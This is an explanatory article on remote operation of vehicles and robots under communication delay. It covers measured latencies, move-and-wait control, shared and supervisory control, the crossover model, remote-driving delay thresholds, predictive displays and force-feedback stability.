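# Who controls a remotely operated system when AI compensates for delay

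## How delayed remote control works, and what "control" can mean

Teleoperation means operating a machine from a distance through a communication link. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016), in *Telerobotics*, trace its modern form to the 1940s and 1950s, when the engineer Raymond Goertz built arms that let people handle radioactive material from behind shielded walls. People now use teleoperation to disarm explosives, repair live power lines, work under the sea, operate on patients and drive cars. Signals take time to travel in each direction, so the operator sees the remote scene as it was a moment ago, and the machine acts on each command a moment after the operator gives it.

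Engineers use software to compensate for the delay. It may estimate what the scene looks like now, change the operator's command before the motors carry it out, or do part of the task alone. Each method moves some decisions from the person to the machine. Whether a human still controls the result depends on what "control" means, and the word covers several things that don't always occur together.

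### One command round the loop

A driver at a desk steers an empty car some distance away. A camera on the car captures an image, a computer compresses it, a mobile network carries it, and a second computer decodes it and displays it on the driver's monitor. The driver sees a parked van and turns the wheel. A sensor reads the wheel's angle, the network carries the reading back, and a controller on the car adjusts the steering accordingly. The camera then films the result, and the cycle repeats.

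Latency in the narrow sense is the time a signal takes to cross the link, which may be a small part of the delay the driver experiences. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, timed the whole loop on a research car in Luxembourg. They fixed gyroscopes to the driver's and the car's steering wheels, put a small lamp in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the driver's monitor, and used satellite signals to synchronize the clocks at both ends. Over a commercial 5G network, the loop took about half a second on average.

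| Stage | Mean delay (ms, rounded) |
|---|---|
| Reading the driver's wheel | 5 |
| Processing the command at both ends | 20 |
| Network, driver to car | 10 |
| Car's controller and steering mechanism | 270 |
| **Command path** | **306** |
| Camera | 120 |
| Preparing and encoding the image | 39 |
| Network, car to driver | 15 |
| Decoding | 11 |
| Monitor | 8 |
| **Video path** | **193** |
| **Whole loop, without the driver's reaction time** | **499** |

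The network accounts for about 25 of the 499 milliseconds. The camera and the steering mechanism account for nearly 400, but Provost and colleagues calculated those two figures by subtracting the other stages from the total, so the figures include any error in the other measurements. The car was standing still in a car park, with the driver's station in a building nearby, and the delay might be longer for a moving car on a busy network.

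Other measurements also show that the network link seldom causes most of the delay in remote driving. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports a delay from camera to screen of mostly 150 to 160 milliseconds, compared with 18 to 20 for the 5G network. Software timing alone can miss much of the delay from camera to screen. In *TeleMultiStream* (2026), a system that sends several video streams to a headset, the software clock starts when the camera hands over a finished frame and stops when the program passes the image to the headset's display system. It leaves out the time the camera needs to take the picture and the time the screen needs to show it, which only an external optical measurement captures.

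A delay figure may cover only part of the control loop. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the camera-to-screen delay averaged 202 milliseconds, which is how old the picture is when the driver sees it. A car at 30 km/h travels about 1.7 metres in that time. With a full loop of 499 milliseconds, it travels about 4.2 metres before a correction can take effect, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts.

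The same confusion occurs in space robotics. Hambuchen, Bluethmann and colleagues, in *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay*, use the speed of light to put the round trip to the Moon at about 1.5 seconds. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and 2.6 to go there and back, so their figure looks like a one-way time mislabeled as a round trip. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, gave five to six seconds for the round trip through a relay satellite. Black also defined the delay that matters to an operator as the round-trip signal time plus any processing time.

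Some of this delay is unavoidable. Khurshid, Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah point out in *Shared Control For Teleoperation With Time Delay* that the speed of light limits links to space, and the speed of sound in water limits acoustic links under the sea. For cars, however, the Luxembourg figures suggest that a faster camera and steering mechanism would remove much of the half-second delay.

### Move and wait

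Steering continuously from a delayed picture leads operators to overcorrect. Suppose an operator sees a gripper to the left of its target and moves it right. The picture still shows the moment before the correction, so the operator moves the gripper further. By the time the first correction appears on the screen, the gripper has overshot the target, and the operator has to correct it again with the same delay.

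In the early 1960s William Ferrell, who worked with Thomas Sheridan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had people operate a simple remote hand that could move in two directions and grasp, and delayed what they saw. They made a small movement without feedback, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next one. According to Black, they kept to this "move and wait" strategy so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take from the delay, the time the task took without delay and the number of separate moves it needed. A task that takes T seconds without delay and needs n waits takes roughly T + n × d seconds when the round-trip delay is d. With a delay of 3.5 seconds, a ten-second task with six waits takes about 31 seconds, not counting the operator's reaction time after each wait.

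Black, a student of Sheridan's, checked whether this held for a more capable arm. He created a 3.5-second delay by running one video tape through two recorders about two thirds of a metre apart, the first recording and the second playing back. Three people stacked blocks, moved pegs between holes and fitted plates over pegs. The move-and-wait strategy still worked, and the time taken still rose in line with the number of waits. The delay hurt performance most in the final positioning, where the task demanded precision.

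Three subjects is a small sample, but the same behaviour has appeared repeatedly. Hambuchen and colleagues call it "bump and wait" and note that astronauts berth large payloads this way even with no signal delay. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving a mobile robot used a milder version, slowing it down as the delay grew. Both methods trade speed for accuracy, so they suit tasks with stationary objects, such as wooden blocks, better than tasks where something like a cyclist can move in the meantime.

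Even when the remote environment stays still while the operator waits for feedback, delay can slow the work considerably, and supervisory control grew out of the attempt to avoid this. The operator sets a goal or approves a plan, and the machine closes the fast control loop with its own sensors, so small corrections do not have to wait for a signal to make the round trip. Ferrell and Sheridan introduced the idea in 1967, comparing it to a manager directing a member of staff. With the NASA robot that Hambuchen and colleagues used, an operator needed 25 seconds to make it grasp a handrail without delay and 48 seconds with a round-trip delay of two seconds. The robot's own grasping routine took 35 seconds and pressed on the rail with at most 28 newtons, while the operator had reached 117 newtons without delay and 137 with it. Sheridan adds in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that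 supervisory control can also help when there is no delay, if a task requires faster reactions than a distant person has.

McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, simulated a pair of fingers that had to place a block in a hole. The operator could use three automatic routines, one to grasp and lift the block, one to find the hole, and one to lower and release the block. While a routine ran, the program ignored the operator's direct commands, though the operator could switch the routine off. The routines reduced the strain of watching more than they saved time. Anecdotal evidence also suggested that operators still wanted to see the picture while a routine ran, to stay confident that it was doing what they had intended.

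### Direct, shared and supervisory control

Engineers usually place remote systems on a scale according to how much the machine does. In direct control, at one end, the operator commands every motion and the machine adds nothing. Supervisory control is at the other end, and NASA uses it for its Mars rovers because signals take minutes to arrive. Shared autonomy, often called "shared control", is in between, and the executed action depends on both the operator's command and the machine's own policy. Niemeyer and colleagues give the example of surgery on a beating heart, where the robot adds the heart's motion to the surgeon's movements so that the surgeon can work as if the heart were still. Many real systems combine all three kinds of control.

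The operator can't always tell from the controls which of these is in use. Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, found that direct control and shared control of cars use the same steering wheel and pedals. Under shared control, however, software on the car checks each command and can override it to prevent a collision. They class both as remote driving (steering, braking or accelerating a vehicle from a distance), which they define as a state in which the system is "fully under remote control". *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) uses the same classification and also states that the vehicle's controller "will overrule and adapt" an unsafe input. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, unless "remote control" merely means that a remote person supplies the commands. In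 remote assistance, by contrast, the vehicle drives itself and a distant person gives it advice or answers.

A second set of terms describes a person's role in a particular act. A human is in the loop if the system can't perform the act until that person does something. A human is on the loop if the system goes ahead unless the person stops it. A human is out of the loop if the system neither needs the person's action nor lets the person intervene. The act has to be named because a person's role can differ from one act to another. The team that sends a rover to a rock is in the loop for the choice of rock but out of it for each turn of the wheels. Many writers use "human-in-the-loop" more loosely, and Niemeyer and colleagues apply it to telerobotics as a whole.

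### Four things that "control" runs together

"Control" can refer to at least four things, so neither vocabulary settles whether a person controls a system. Authority concerns whose command the system executes, or whose prevails when two conflict. Influence is how much the outcome would have changed if the operator had acted differently. The sense of agency is a person's feeling of controlling an event. Responsibility concerns who must answer for the result, legally or morally. In an old car with a mechanical steering column, the driver nearly always has all four, which is probably why people use one word for all of them.

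*Steer with Me* (Schimpe and Diermeyer, 2020) describes a design in which the steering angle applied to the car can differ from the one the remote driver commands. The driver sets the speed and the steering angle. Every 50 milliseconds, software on the car computes a steering angle that stays close to the driver's, changes smoothly and keeps the front corners of the car outside a boundary around each obstacle for the next 2.4 seconds. In one simulated run, the driver intends to go straight past four parked vehicles at three metres per second but misjudges the distance to the third. Without the software, the car enters the boundary around that vehicle, whereas with it, the car steers differently from the driver's command and stays clear.

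The driver has authority over the speed throughout this run and over the steering for most of it, but the software has authority over the steering while the car is beside the third vehicle. Designers can divide authority differently. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a driving simulator, and in one mode a light push on the wheel took all authority away from the automation. A remote driver's wheel has no mechanical connection to the car. *Steering Action-aware Adaptive Cruise Control for Teleoperated Driving* (2022) calls this arrangement "uncoupled" shared control. The human's command is a reference that the automation can override.

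The driver had little influence over the clearance, because the software would probably have held the car at much the same boundary even if the driver had aimed a little closer to the third vehicle. The driver could still have made the outcome quite different by braking or choosing another row. A formal right to cancel the correction would not add much influence by itself. On a loop like the one in Luxembourg, the car would travel about 1.5 metres before a cancellation could take effect, even if the driver reacted instantly.

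It is harder to say what the driver would feel, because Schimpe and Diermeyer simulated the driver too. A real driver might well believe that the steering was their own if the car passed smoothly and the screen showed no sign of a correction, but might not if the wheel pushed back. To imitate feedback through the wheel or the screen, the model moved the simulated driver's command a quarter of the way towards the angle that the software had just applied, so the recorded "human" command already partly reflected the software's steering.

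Responsibility need not follow any of the other three. An employer or a court could hold the driver to account for a scrape beside the third vehicle, even though the software made the final decision there. George and colleagues describe this tension in ordinary, partially automated cars, whose drivers do less of the driving but remain legally accountable.

But a difference between the commanded and the applied steering angle doesn't always mean the driver has lost control. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (Ding and Eskandarian, 2026) describes a system that also puts software between the remote driver and the wheels. It turns the driver's commands into a desired path and speed, and a small neural network then adjusts force and steering to make up for slopes, wind and banked roads that the driver can't feel. In simulation at 60 km/h, after a sudden slope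 and headwind, the car returned to the desired speed in 7.6 seconds, compared with 32.2 seconds with a conventional controller. A log of steering angles would show a gap both here and in the car park example, but this system changes the command to deliver what the driver asked for, which probably increases the driver's influence over the car's path, while the one in the car park changes it because it would have led to a collision.

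Whether the operator keeps authority, influence, the feeling of control or responsibility when a machine hides the delay may vary from one decision to another in the same drive. It depends first on which decisions the operator could still have made without help despite the delay.

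## Working out which decisions a delayed operator can still make

Remote operators can choose a destination despite almost any delay, but they may not be able to hold a car straight in gusty wind, because a short gust ends before their correction reaches the wheels. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974), written for NATO's aerospace research group, describes a model that gives a rough idea of the boundary between these two kinds of task.

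### How fast a person can correct an error

In the experiments, a person watched an error on a screen and tried to cancel it with a small, stiff stick that moved a simulated vehicle. When the stick set the vehicle's speed, the person's movements were roughly a scaled copy of the error, 0.14 seconds late. When the stick set its acceleration, the person responded to how fast the error was changing, and the lag grew to 0.43 seconds. People adapted to most of the vehicles so that person and vehicle together behaved much the same.

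The crossover model describes that common behaviour. Person and vehicle together reduce an error at a rate proportional to its size a moment earlier:

rate of correction = ω_c × (error T seconds ago)

T is the total delay around the loop, including the person's own. The crossover frequency, ω_c, measures how strongly the person responds. At this frequency the correction is the same size as the error, and for errors that change faster it is smaller.

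Suppose the error swings back and forth at ω radians per second, where 2π radians make one full swing. The correction lags a quarter of a swing (π/2 radians) behind the error even without delay, because it takes time to build up. The delay adds a further ωT. If the total lag reaches half a swing (π radians), each correction arrives when the error has already reversed, and makes it worse. If this happens at the crossover frequency, the swings never die out. The phase margin is the distance from that point:

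phase margin = π − π/2 − ω_c T = π/2 − ω_c T

Engineers commonly leave a phase margin of 45 degrees (π/4 radians) so that the swings fade fairly quickly. That gives ω_c = π/(4T), or about 0.785/T. An operator who responded twice as strongly would have no margin left.

With a human delay of 0.2 seconds and no link, the crossover frequency is 3.93 radians per second, or one swing every 1.6 seconds. If the link and the equipment add half a second for the round trip, T rises to 0.7 seconds and the crossover frequency drops to 1.12 radians per second, or one swing every 5.6 seconds. With this margin, a swing at the crossover frequency always takes eight times the total delay, so the limit is easy to work out for other links.

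McRuer and Krendel describe the feedback loop as "effectively inoperative" at frequencies well above the crossover. A gust that pushes a car sideways and stops within two seconds is therefore too fast for a driver with half a second of added delay to correct. Only a machine on the car can correct it, as the small neural network that Ding and Eskandarian put between driver and wheels is meant to do. Neither a more attentive driver nor a rule giving the driver authority over the steering would change this much.

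Delay also increases the error caused by slower disturbances. For disturbances well below the crossover frequency ω_c, McRuer and Krendel derive a "1/3 law", under which the typical error is inversely proportional to ω_c. The extra half second of delay would lower ω_c enough to make this error about three and a half times as large.

The model covers only a person who reacts to errors. A driver who sees a bend coming can start to turn before there is any error to correct, and delay does much less harm to a movement planned in advance. The human delay it uses is also a round number. *Enhanced Teleoperation Interfaces for Multi-Second Latency Conditions* (Luz, Silva and Ventura, 2023) cites Sheridan for a minimum response time of about 0.2 seconds, but McRuer and Krendel's examples run from 0.07 to 0.43 seconds. Still, the basic idea that delay limits how fast the loop can work seems sound.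 *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* also treats delay this way, and a tracking experiment with a human operator supported its analysis.

In *The effect of bandwidth on telerobot system performance*, people used a remote arm to put a peg in a hole and take it out again. Their performance dropped significantly when the arm's joints could follow only 0.5 swings per second. The delayed operator's limit of 0.18 swings per second is nearly three times lower, although the comparison is loose because the 0.5 figure describes only the arm, not the person.

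### How far the machine travels on an old picture

At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), a car travels 5 metres during a half-second loop like the one in Luxembourg. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the driver takes one second to react, and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Without delay, the car covers 10 metres during the reaction and 10 while braking, and stops just in time. With half a second of delay, it starts braking 5 metres later and is still travelling at about 25 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

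The driver can allow for some of the delay. If the obstacle is a parked van, an experienced driver can guess how much closer it is than it looks, and a predictive display can help by showing an estimate of the current scene. Neither helps with a pedestrian who stepped out after the camera took the most recent picture to reach the driver.

### Delays of two and four seconds

In *Comparative Analysis of Model-Based Predictive Shared Control for Delayed Operation* (Costi, Scimeca and colleagues, 2021), five people lowered a robot arm onto a cube and judged whether the cube was hard or soft from a map of the pressure at the arm's tip. Their commands reached the arm immediately, but the pressure map came back after 0, 2 or 4 seconds. Each person did ten trials at each delay in each of four control modes, for a total of 600 trials.

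| Mode | Who moved the arm | Accuracy as the delay grew |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | The person | Fell rapidly from 90% |
| Human control with prediction | The person, who also saw an estimate of the current pressure | Fell less |
| Shared control | Both, with a varying weight | Appeared to rise |
| Robot control | The robot | Stayed between 80% and 85% |

When people controlled the arm, they saw the contact too late and pressed too far, then backed off too late and lost contact. Increasing the delay from two to four seconds didn't make this more common, but it made the swings wider. The arm moved at half a millimetre per second, so a four-second delay let it travel only 2 millimetres too far. That was enough to overload the sensor, which suggests that the distance travelled during the delay matters mainly relative to how much error the task allows.

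Under robot control, people made no decisions about movement, but they still decided whether the cube was hard or soft, and did so faster than in any other mode. They could wait four seconds to make that decision, but not to stop pressing. The robot had a similar problem because it also chose its target from delayed pressure readings. It pressed deeper than people did, and in one four-second trial it kept pushing against the cube until the readings caught up.

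In shared control, the arm's speed was a weighted average of the speeds commanded by the robot and the person. The assistance weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the robot's share, rose as the robot's model of the cube became more certain. It also rose with the delay. Costi and colleagues suggest that people's wider swings made the model more certain by giving it readings from more heights. If that's right, people lost part of their control because their own delayed corrections gave the robot more information about the cube.

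Every participant went through the modes and delays in the same order, starting with human control and no delay. Practice may explain some of the advantage of the later modes, and perhaps the apparent rise in accuracy under shared control. It can't easily explain why accuracy fell under human control as the delay grew, since people had more practice by the time they reached the longer delays. The study tested only five people and one direction of movement, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

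### Where the 300-millisecond limit for driving comes from

Papers on remote driving often put the longest tolerable delay at about 300 milliseconds. The 2024 review *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, for example, gives a preferred threshold of less than 250 or 300 milliseconds.

One source of the number is a small simulator test. In *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, Neumeier, Walelgne and colleagues (2019) had five people steer between pylons and found that controlled driving became "nearly impossible" above 300 milliseconds of delay. They subtracted about 50 milliseconds for sensors and actuators to get a network limit of 250 milliseconds. They then drove about 5,200 kilometres around Germany, and about 96% of the round-trip network times they measured were below that limit.

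The 50-millisecond allowance now looks far too small for some cars. For the car in Luxembourg, everything except the network took about 474 milliseconds, so it would have exceeded the 300-millisecond limit even with no network delay.

Another simulator study from 2019 supports a limit in this region, but only for some tasks. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports that the study compared delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds and found that driving was not significantly worse at 150, but clearly worse at 300 on hard tasks such as the pylons. People often coped with 300 milliseconds when the driving was simple or slow.

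Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested 25 people on a simulated route with roadworks, pedestrians and a rolling obstacle. They measured a delay of about 413 milliseconds in the simulator itself and added another 100 or 300, so the total delay in their "300 millisecond" condition was about 700. The participants could still drive with more than 300 milliseconds of total delay. Their average speed hardly changed, but they reversed the steering more often with the longer delay.

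The crash rate was 2.29 times as high with 300 milliseconds of added delay as with 100, but crashes were rare and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55. The data are consistent with anything from a small decrease in crashes to a very large increase, so they can't show that 700 milliseconds is safe.

The difference between added and total delay makes other studies hard to compare. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, had 29 students drive through a simulated city with traffic lights, pedestrians and overtaking. Driving with a delay of 150 milliseconds was not significantly worse than with 50, though steering and braking were slightly sharper. An earlier simulator study by Musicant and others, on roads between towns, found more sharp steering at 150 milliseconds and a clearer increase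 at 250.

Delay also limits automated remote drivers. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) replaced the human driver with a program that followed the lane markings in the delayed video. The program drove a simulated car at 30 km/h, with 30 runs for each combination of delays.

| Delay added to video (ms, one way) | Delay added to commands (ms, one way) | Runs completed |
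|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 75 | 0 | 93% |
| 150 | 0 | 50% |
| 225 | 0 | 37% |
| 150 | 75 | 30% |
| 225 | 100 | 10% |

The program failed at delays that people in other simulators managed. A likely reason is that its settings stayed the same as the delay grew, while a person can slow down or steer more gently. Faster reactions alone don't remove the limit, so replacing a distant human with a distant computer would not solve the problem.

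Sources disagree on whether delay matters more in one direction. The 2024 review calls a delay in commands more alarming than a delay in the picture, but in the crossover model only the total delay matters. Khalil and Kwon added 225 milliseconds to the loop, either all to the video or split between video and commands. The program completed 11 of 30 runs in one case and 9 of 30 in the other, a difference too small to mean much. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite a 2006 study of ground robots in which the direction of the delay made no difference.

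Tests on real vehicles suggest that a safe latency limit depends on speed. Without driver assistance and with a latency of 500 milliseconds, Ding and Eskandarian's small test vehicle crossed the edge of its lane by 15 centimetres on a banked road at 1.2 metres per second, about walking pace. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, the steering could take up to 750 milliseconds to respond, and the researchers considered the car safe only below 20 km/h. A single 300-millisecond threshold is too strict for a slow car in an empty yard and probably too lenient for a fast one in traffic.

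### Which decisions remain at each delay

The table combines these results with the crossover calculation, using a human delay of 0.2 seconds. The delays at the top are for the full round trip, including equipment delay. "Machine" means that a person is too late to make the decision, so nobody makes it if the machine can't.

| Decision and its usual time scale | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 3 s | Several minutes |
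|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Length of a swing at the crossover frequency* | *2.4 s* | *5.6 s* | *26 s* | *Tens of minutes or more* |
| Collision avoidance (about a second) | Person, with a little less room to stop | Machine, except at low speed | Machine | Machine |
| Steering (a few seconds) | Person | Person, at reduced speed | Person, in short moves with waits | Machine |
| Choice of route (tens of seconds or more) | Person | Person | Person | Person in advance, machine for detours |
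| Choice of goal (minutes or more) | Person | Person | Person | Person |

The two right-hand columns match how people operate rovers. Luz and colleagues estimate that a signal takes about three seconds to travel to the Moon and back. An operator on Earth can still command the wheels with that delay, but usually has to move the rover a little and wait to see the result. A round trip to Mars takes between 8.6 and 40 minutes, so operators send sequences of commands, such as positions to reach.

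The time scales in the first column are only typical, and what a delayed operator can decide in practice depends on the actual deadline. Choosing a route usually allows plenty of time, but a driver who sees a blocked motorway exit at the last moment has a second or two. A collision between two slow ships might take a minute to develop, which can leave a person enough time to respond even with a delay of several seconds.

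A machine that can safely stop and wait can also turn an urgent decision into one without a deadline. But the machine has to notice that it needs help, and a person then has to solve the problem. Luz and colleagues describe a test of an autonomous survey robot in which people had to step in every 24 minutes on average, for 5.6 minutes each time. A single exchange of messages with Mars would take longer than one of those interventions.

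### Keeping control by slowing down

The simplest way to leave decisions with the operator is to slow the machine down. The operator then has more time to react to bends and kerbs, and the machine travels less far during the delay. The operator still gives every command, and no software has to change them.

The crossover model can be used to estimate how much slower a machine must go when delay is added. Half a second of added delay lowers the crossover frequency by a factor of 3.5. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), a car covers 16 metres during one cycle at the original crossover frequency and 56 metres at the lower one. To cover only 16 metres per cycle with the added delay, the driver has to slow to about 10 km/h.

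People seem to slow down less than this. Musicant and colleagues describe an experiment by Brudnak in which a delay of 500 milliseconds reduced the speed of a simulated ground vehicle by 30% and increased its deviation from the path by 148%. The model predicts a similar increase of 145%, because the deviation would be 3.5 times the original at full speed, and driving at 0.7 times that speed reduces it to 2.45 times. The match is partly luck, because assuming a human delay of 0.3 seconds instead of 0.2 would give 87%. Even so, it suggests that the drivers slowed down considerably but recovered only part of the accuracy they had lost.

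Slowing down can also protect whatever the machine touches. In the experiment by Costi and colleagues, people with full control moved more slowly when there was a delay, and they still pressed less deeply into the cubes than the robot did. But they took longer to reach the cube and much longer to decide.

Delay can make driving on the road much slower. In *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), a remote operator drove a test vehicle through a construction site at an average of 4.1 km/h, although the system allowed 36. At 4.1 km/h, 60 metres take 53 seconds, compared with 6 seconds at 36. Delay may not have been the only reason for the low speed, as construction sites are difficult to drive through. When the operator instead set six or seven points for the vehicle to follow by itself, the speed was more even, but the average was only slightly higher, at 4.3 km/h.

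Slowing the vehicle to compensate for delay has other limits. A slow car on a motorway is a hazard to the traffic behind it, and an aeroplane must fly fast enough to stay up. Slowing a car shortens its stopping distance but has no effect on the speed of a cyclist or a gust of wind.

It also matters who sets the speed. Neumeier and colleagues suggest lowering the vehicle's maximum speed when the network is poor. If software does this automatically, it takes the choice of speed from the driver so that they can keep steering. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* proposes a more direct limit. The operator still gives every command, but the hand controller resists their movements so that they can't give commands too fast for the loop to remain stable.

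## When the operator sees or feels a prediction

Slowing down keeps the decisions with the operator but makes the task take longer. A predictive display can save some of that time without changing the commands. Software at the operator's end applies each command to a model of the remote machine and shows the result at once, so the operator's movements seem to take effect without delay. The real machine makes the same movements later.

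### How a predictor works

When the driver of a remote rover pushes a stick forward, the command goes to the rover and to a model on the driver's own computer. The model starts from the latest picture and position received from the rover, then applies every command whose effect is not yet visible in that picture to work out where the rover should be. The screen shows the rover, or the view from it, at that position. Each new picture resets the model, so its errors can't build up for longer than the delay.

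For movements that the driver commands, the loop is now about as short as it would be without a link, so the crossover limit matters much less. But the driver doesn't control pedestrians or gusts of wind, and information about them still has to cross the link.

How far ahead the model must predict depends on which delay the display is meant to hide. Suppose pictures take 0.2 seconds to reach the driver of a car and commands take 0.3 seconds to act on it. To show the street as it is now, the model has to predict 0.2 seconds past the latest picture, but the driver would still see the car respond to the wheel 0.3 seconds late. To hide that lag too, the model has to predict 0.5 seconds past the latest picture, so that the display shows the street as it should be when the command takes effect, including things that haven't happened yet.

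The timeline below uses such a half-second display. The car travels at 10 metres per second, and the driver takes one second to react to a pedestrian.

| Time | On the street | On the display |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A pedestrian steps off the kerb | The road is clear |
| 0.1 s | The pedestrian is in the road | The driver nudges the wheel and the view shifts at once, but the road is still clear |
| 0.2 s | The car has travelled 2 metres | The first picture of the pedestrian arrives, and the software draws them 5 metres closer than the camera saw them |
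| 1.2 s | The car has travelled 12 metres | The driver brakes, and the view slows at once |
| 1.5 s | The car begins to brake, after 15 metres | The view has been slowing for 0.3 seconds |

The pedestrian would appear and the car would start braking at the same times with the plain delayed picture as with the predictive display. The display only gives the driver a better idea of the distance. It may also do some harm at 0.1 seconds, when the view responds like a live one and the road looks empty. A driver watching delayed video is reminded of the delay with every turn of the wheel, and the predictive display removes that reminder.

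A model might go further and predict that someone walking towards the kerb is about to step off. That could give the driver more time to react, but the display could also show a pedestrian in the road when the person had stopped at the kerb.

### Drawing the machine ahead of its picture

The best-known early version comes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. *The phantom robot* (Bejczy, Kim and Venema, 1990) describes a computer-generated robot arm drawn over the camera picture of the real one. The operator moved the phantom without delay, and the real arm followed once the commands arrived. In a simple tapping task with a long delay, the phantom improved performance significantly while the arm moved through free space. More general work in three dimensions seemed to need a stereoscopic display or two views. *Predictive Display For Teleoperation With Delay* (1992), a NASA brief by the same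 three engineers, describes graphics with depth, perspective and lighting cues for this purpose.

It makes sense that the gain appeared in free motion, where the arm's path depends almost entirely on its geometry and the operator's commands. The computer has both. Once the arm touches an object, the model also needs to represent that object.

In *The Effects of Predictive Displays on Performance in Driving Tasks*, Matheson, Donmez and colleagues compared two predictive displays on a real rover, with a three-second delay to imitate driving on the Moon. The "avatar" display left the delayed picture unchanged and drew a green outline on the ground where the rover should be now, with white outlines for its recent positions. The "projected" display cropped and stretched the delayed picture to imitate the view from the rover's present position. Twelve students drove the rover through an obstacle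 course using each display, plain delayed video and live video.

Both displays removed at least half of the difference in median driving time between delayed and live video. The students kept to the middle of the gaps between obstacles better with live video, and neither display measurably changed how well they did this. Everyone drove with live video last, so practice may have helped them on those runs. The students were also told to finish as fast as they could without a collision, so they may have used the better view to drive faster instead of leaving more clearance. The obstacles stood still, and both displays relied on the ground being flat, so they would have shown the rover in the wrong place on a slope.

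*Augmented Reality Predictive Displays to Help Mitigate the Effects of Delayed Telesurgery* (2018) applies the phantom idea to surgical robots, drawing the predicted instruments over the camera picture at a round-trip delay of one second. In *Prescient teleoperation of humanoid robots* (2021), the robot instead predicts what the operator is about to do and does it early, so that with a delay of one to two seconds the real pictures arrive just as the operator makes the movement. The operator then sees real pictures of a robot that has acted on a predicted command.

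### Generating the whole picture

Video models could in principle predict everything in view, including other traffic. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (Khalil and Kwon, May 2026) tests whether off-the-shelf models can do this.

Khalil and Kwon treat the delay as a number of missing video frames. At 15 frames per second, a 400-millisecond delay is six frames. The model receives the nine latest frames, or in two cases only the last one, and generates the next eight. For a 400-millisecond delay, the display would show the sixth. Because each run generates all eight, it covers any delay up to 533 milliseconds.

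The footage came from a simulated town in which a program did the driving. Khalil and Kwon ran five public models on it without further training, and measured how far each generated pixel was from the true one on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the results for pictures of 512 by 320 pixels. To keep up with the camera, a model would have to generate each picture in 0.067 seconds.

| Model | Mean error | Seconds per picture | Error from first to eighth picture |
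|---|---|---|---|
| LTX 2B | 11.6 | 3.17 | Rose slightly |
| LTX 13B | 19.6 | 3.85 | Rose slightly |
| Wan I2V 1.3B | 23.5 | 2.92 | Rose steadily |
| Wan VACE 1.3B | 32.1 | 3.82 | Started high and rose |
| SVD 1.1 | 83.2 | 1.54 | Rose sharply |

No model had a low, stable error and ran fast enough. The most accurate, LTX 2B, was about 47 times too slow. SVD was the fastest, at 1.31 seconds per smaller picture, but that is still about 20 times too slow, and its pictures soon stopped resembling the street. Its eight pictures took 10.5 seconds to generate, and a car moving at 10 metres per second would travel 105 metres in that time.

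This is partly because developers build these models to make long, realistic clips, for which speed and short-term accuracy matter less. Khalil and Kwon also ran the models on a single graphics card without optimization, and at lower resolutions than those mostly used in training. The larger LTX model was less accurate than the smaller one.

The error figures are hard to interpret because the study doesn't compare them with the error from leaving the last picture on the screen. Successive pictures from a slow car look much alike, so the old picture might score fairly well too. Averaging over pixels also gives little weight to small objects that matter a lot. A distant pedestrian might cover 10 by 25 pixels, about 0.15% of the picture. If a model left the pedestrian out and each of those pixels was wrong by 100, the mean error would rise by only 0.15.

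Khalil and Kwon tested no human operators, so nobody knows from this work whether people would drive better or worse with generated pictures.

Speed may already be less of an obstacle. *RynnWorld-Teleop* (July 2026) describes a model that turns an operator's hand movements into video from a robot's point of view, fast enough for the operator to control the robot in the video as they watch. But the model replaces the real robot to collect training demonstrations. It generates the video from a single picture of a scene, so the video doesn't have to match what is happening at a distant site. A display for remote driving would need the same speed and would also have to match a street that keeps changing.

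### Keeping a delayed force link stable

Some systems let the operator feel what the robot touches by using motors in the hand controller to push against the hand. Delay makes this difficult. If the operator presses the robot against a wall and then pulls away, the wall's push reaches the hand when it is already retreating and drives it further back. The link has added energy that neither the operator nor the wall supplied. If this keeps happening, the hand and robot can swing back and forth with growing force.

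Engineers often prevent this by making the system passive, which means that it can't give out more energy than it has received or had stored at the start. For a force link, the condition is:

∫ (power from the operator − power delivered to the surroundings) dt ≥ −(energy stored at the start)

Power here is force times velocity. Niemeyer and colleagues explain that this condition is useful because a combination of passive parts is itself passive and stable. The designer therefore needs no detailed model of the operator's arm or of whatever the robot might touch, provided the surroundings contain no motors of their own.

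The simplest method adds damping, a resistance that grows with speed. If a virtual spring of stiffness K connects the hand controller and the robot, and the delay is constant, this much damping is enough:

damping > K × (round-trip delay) / 2

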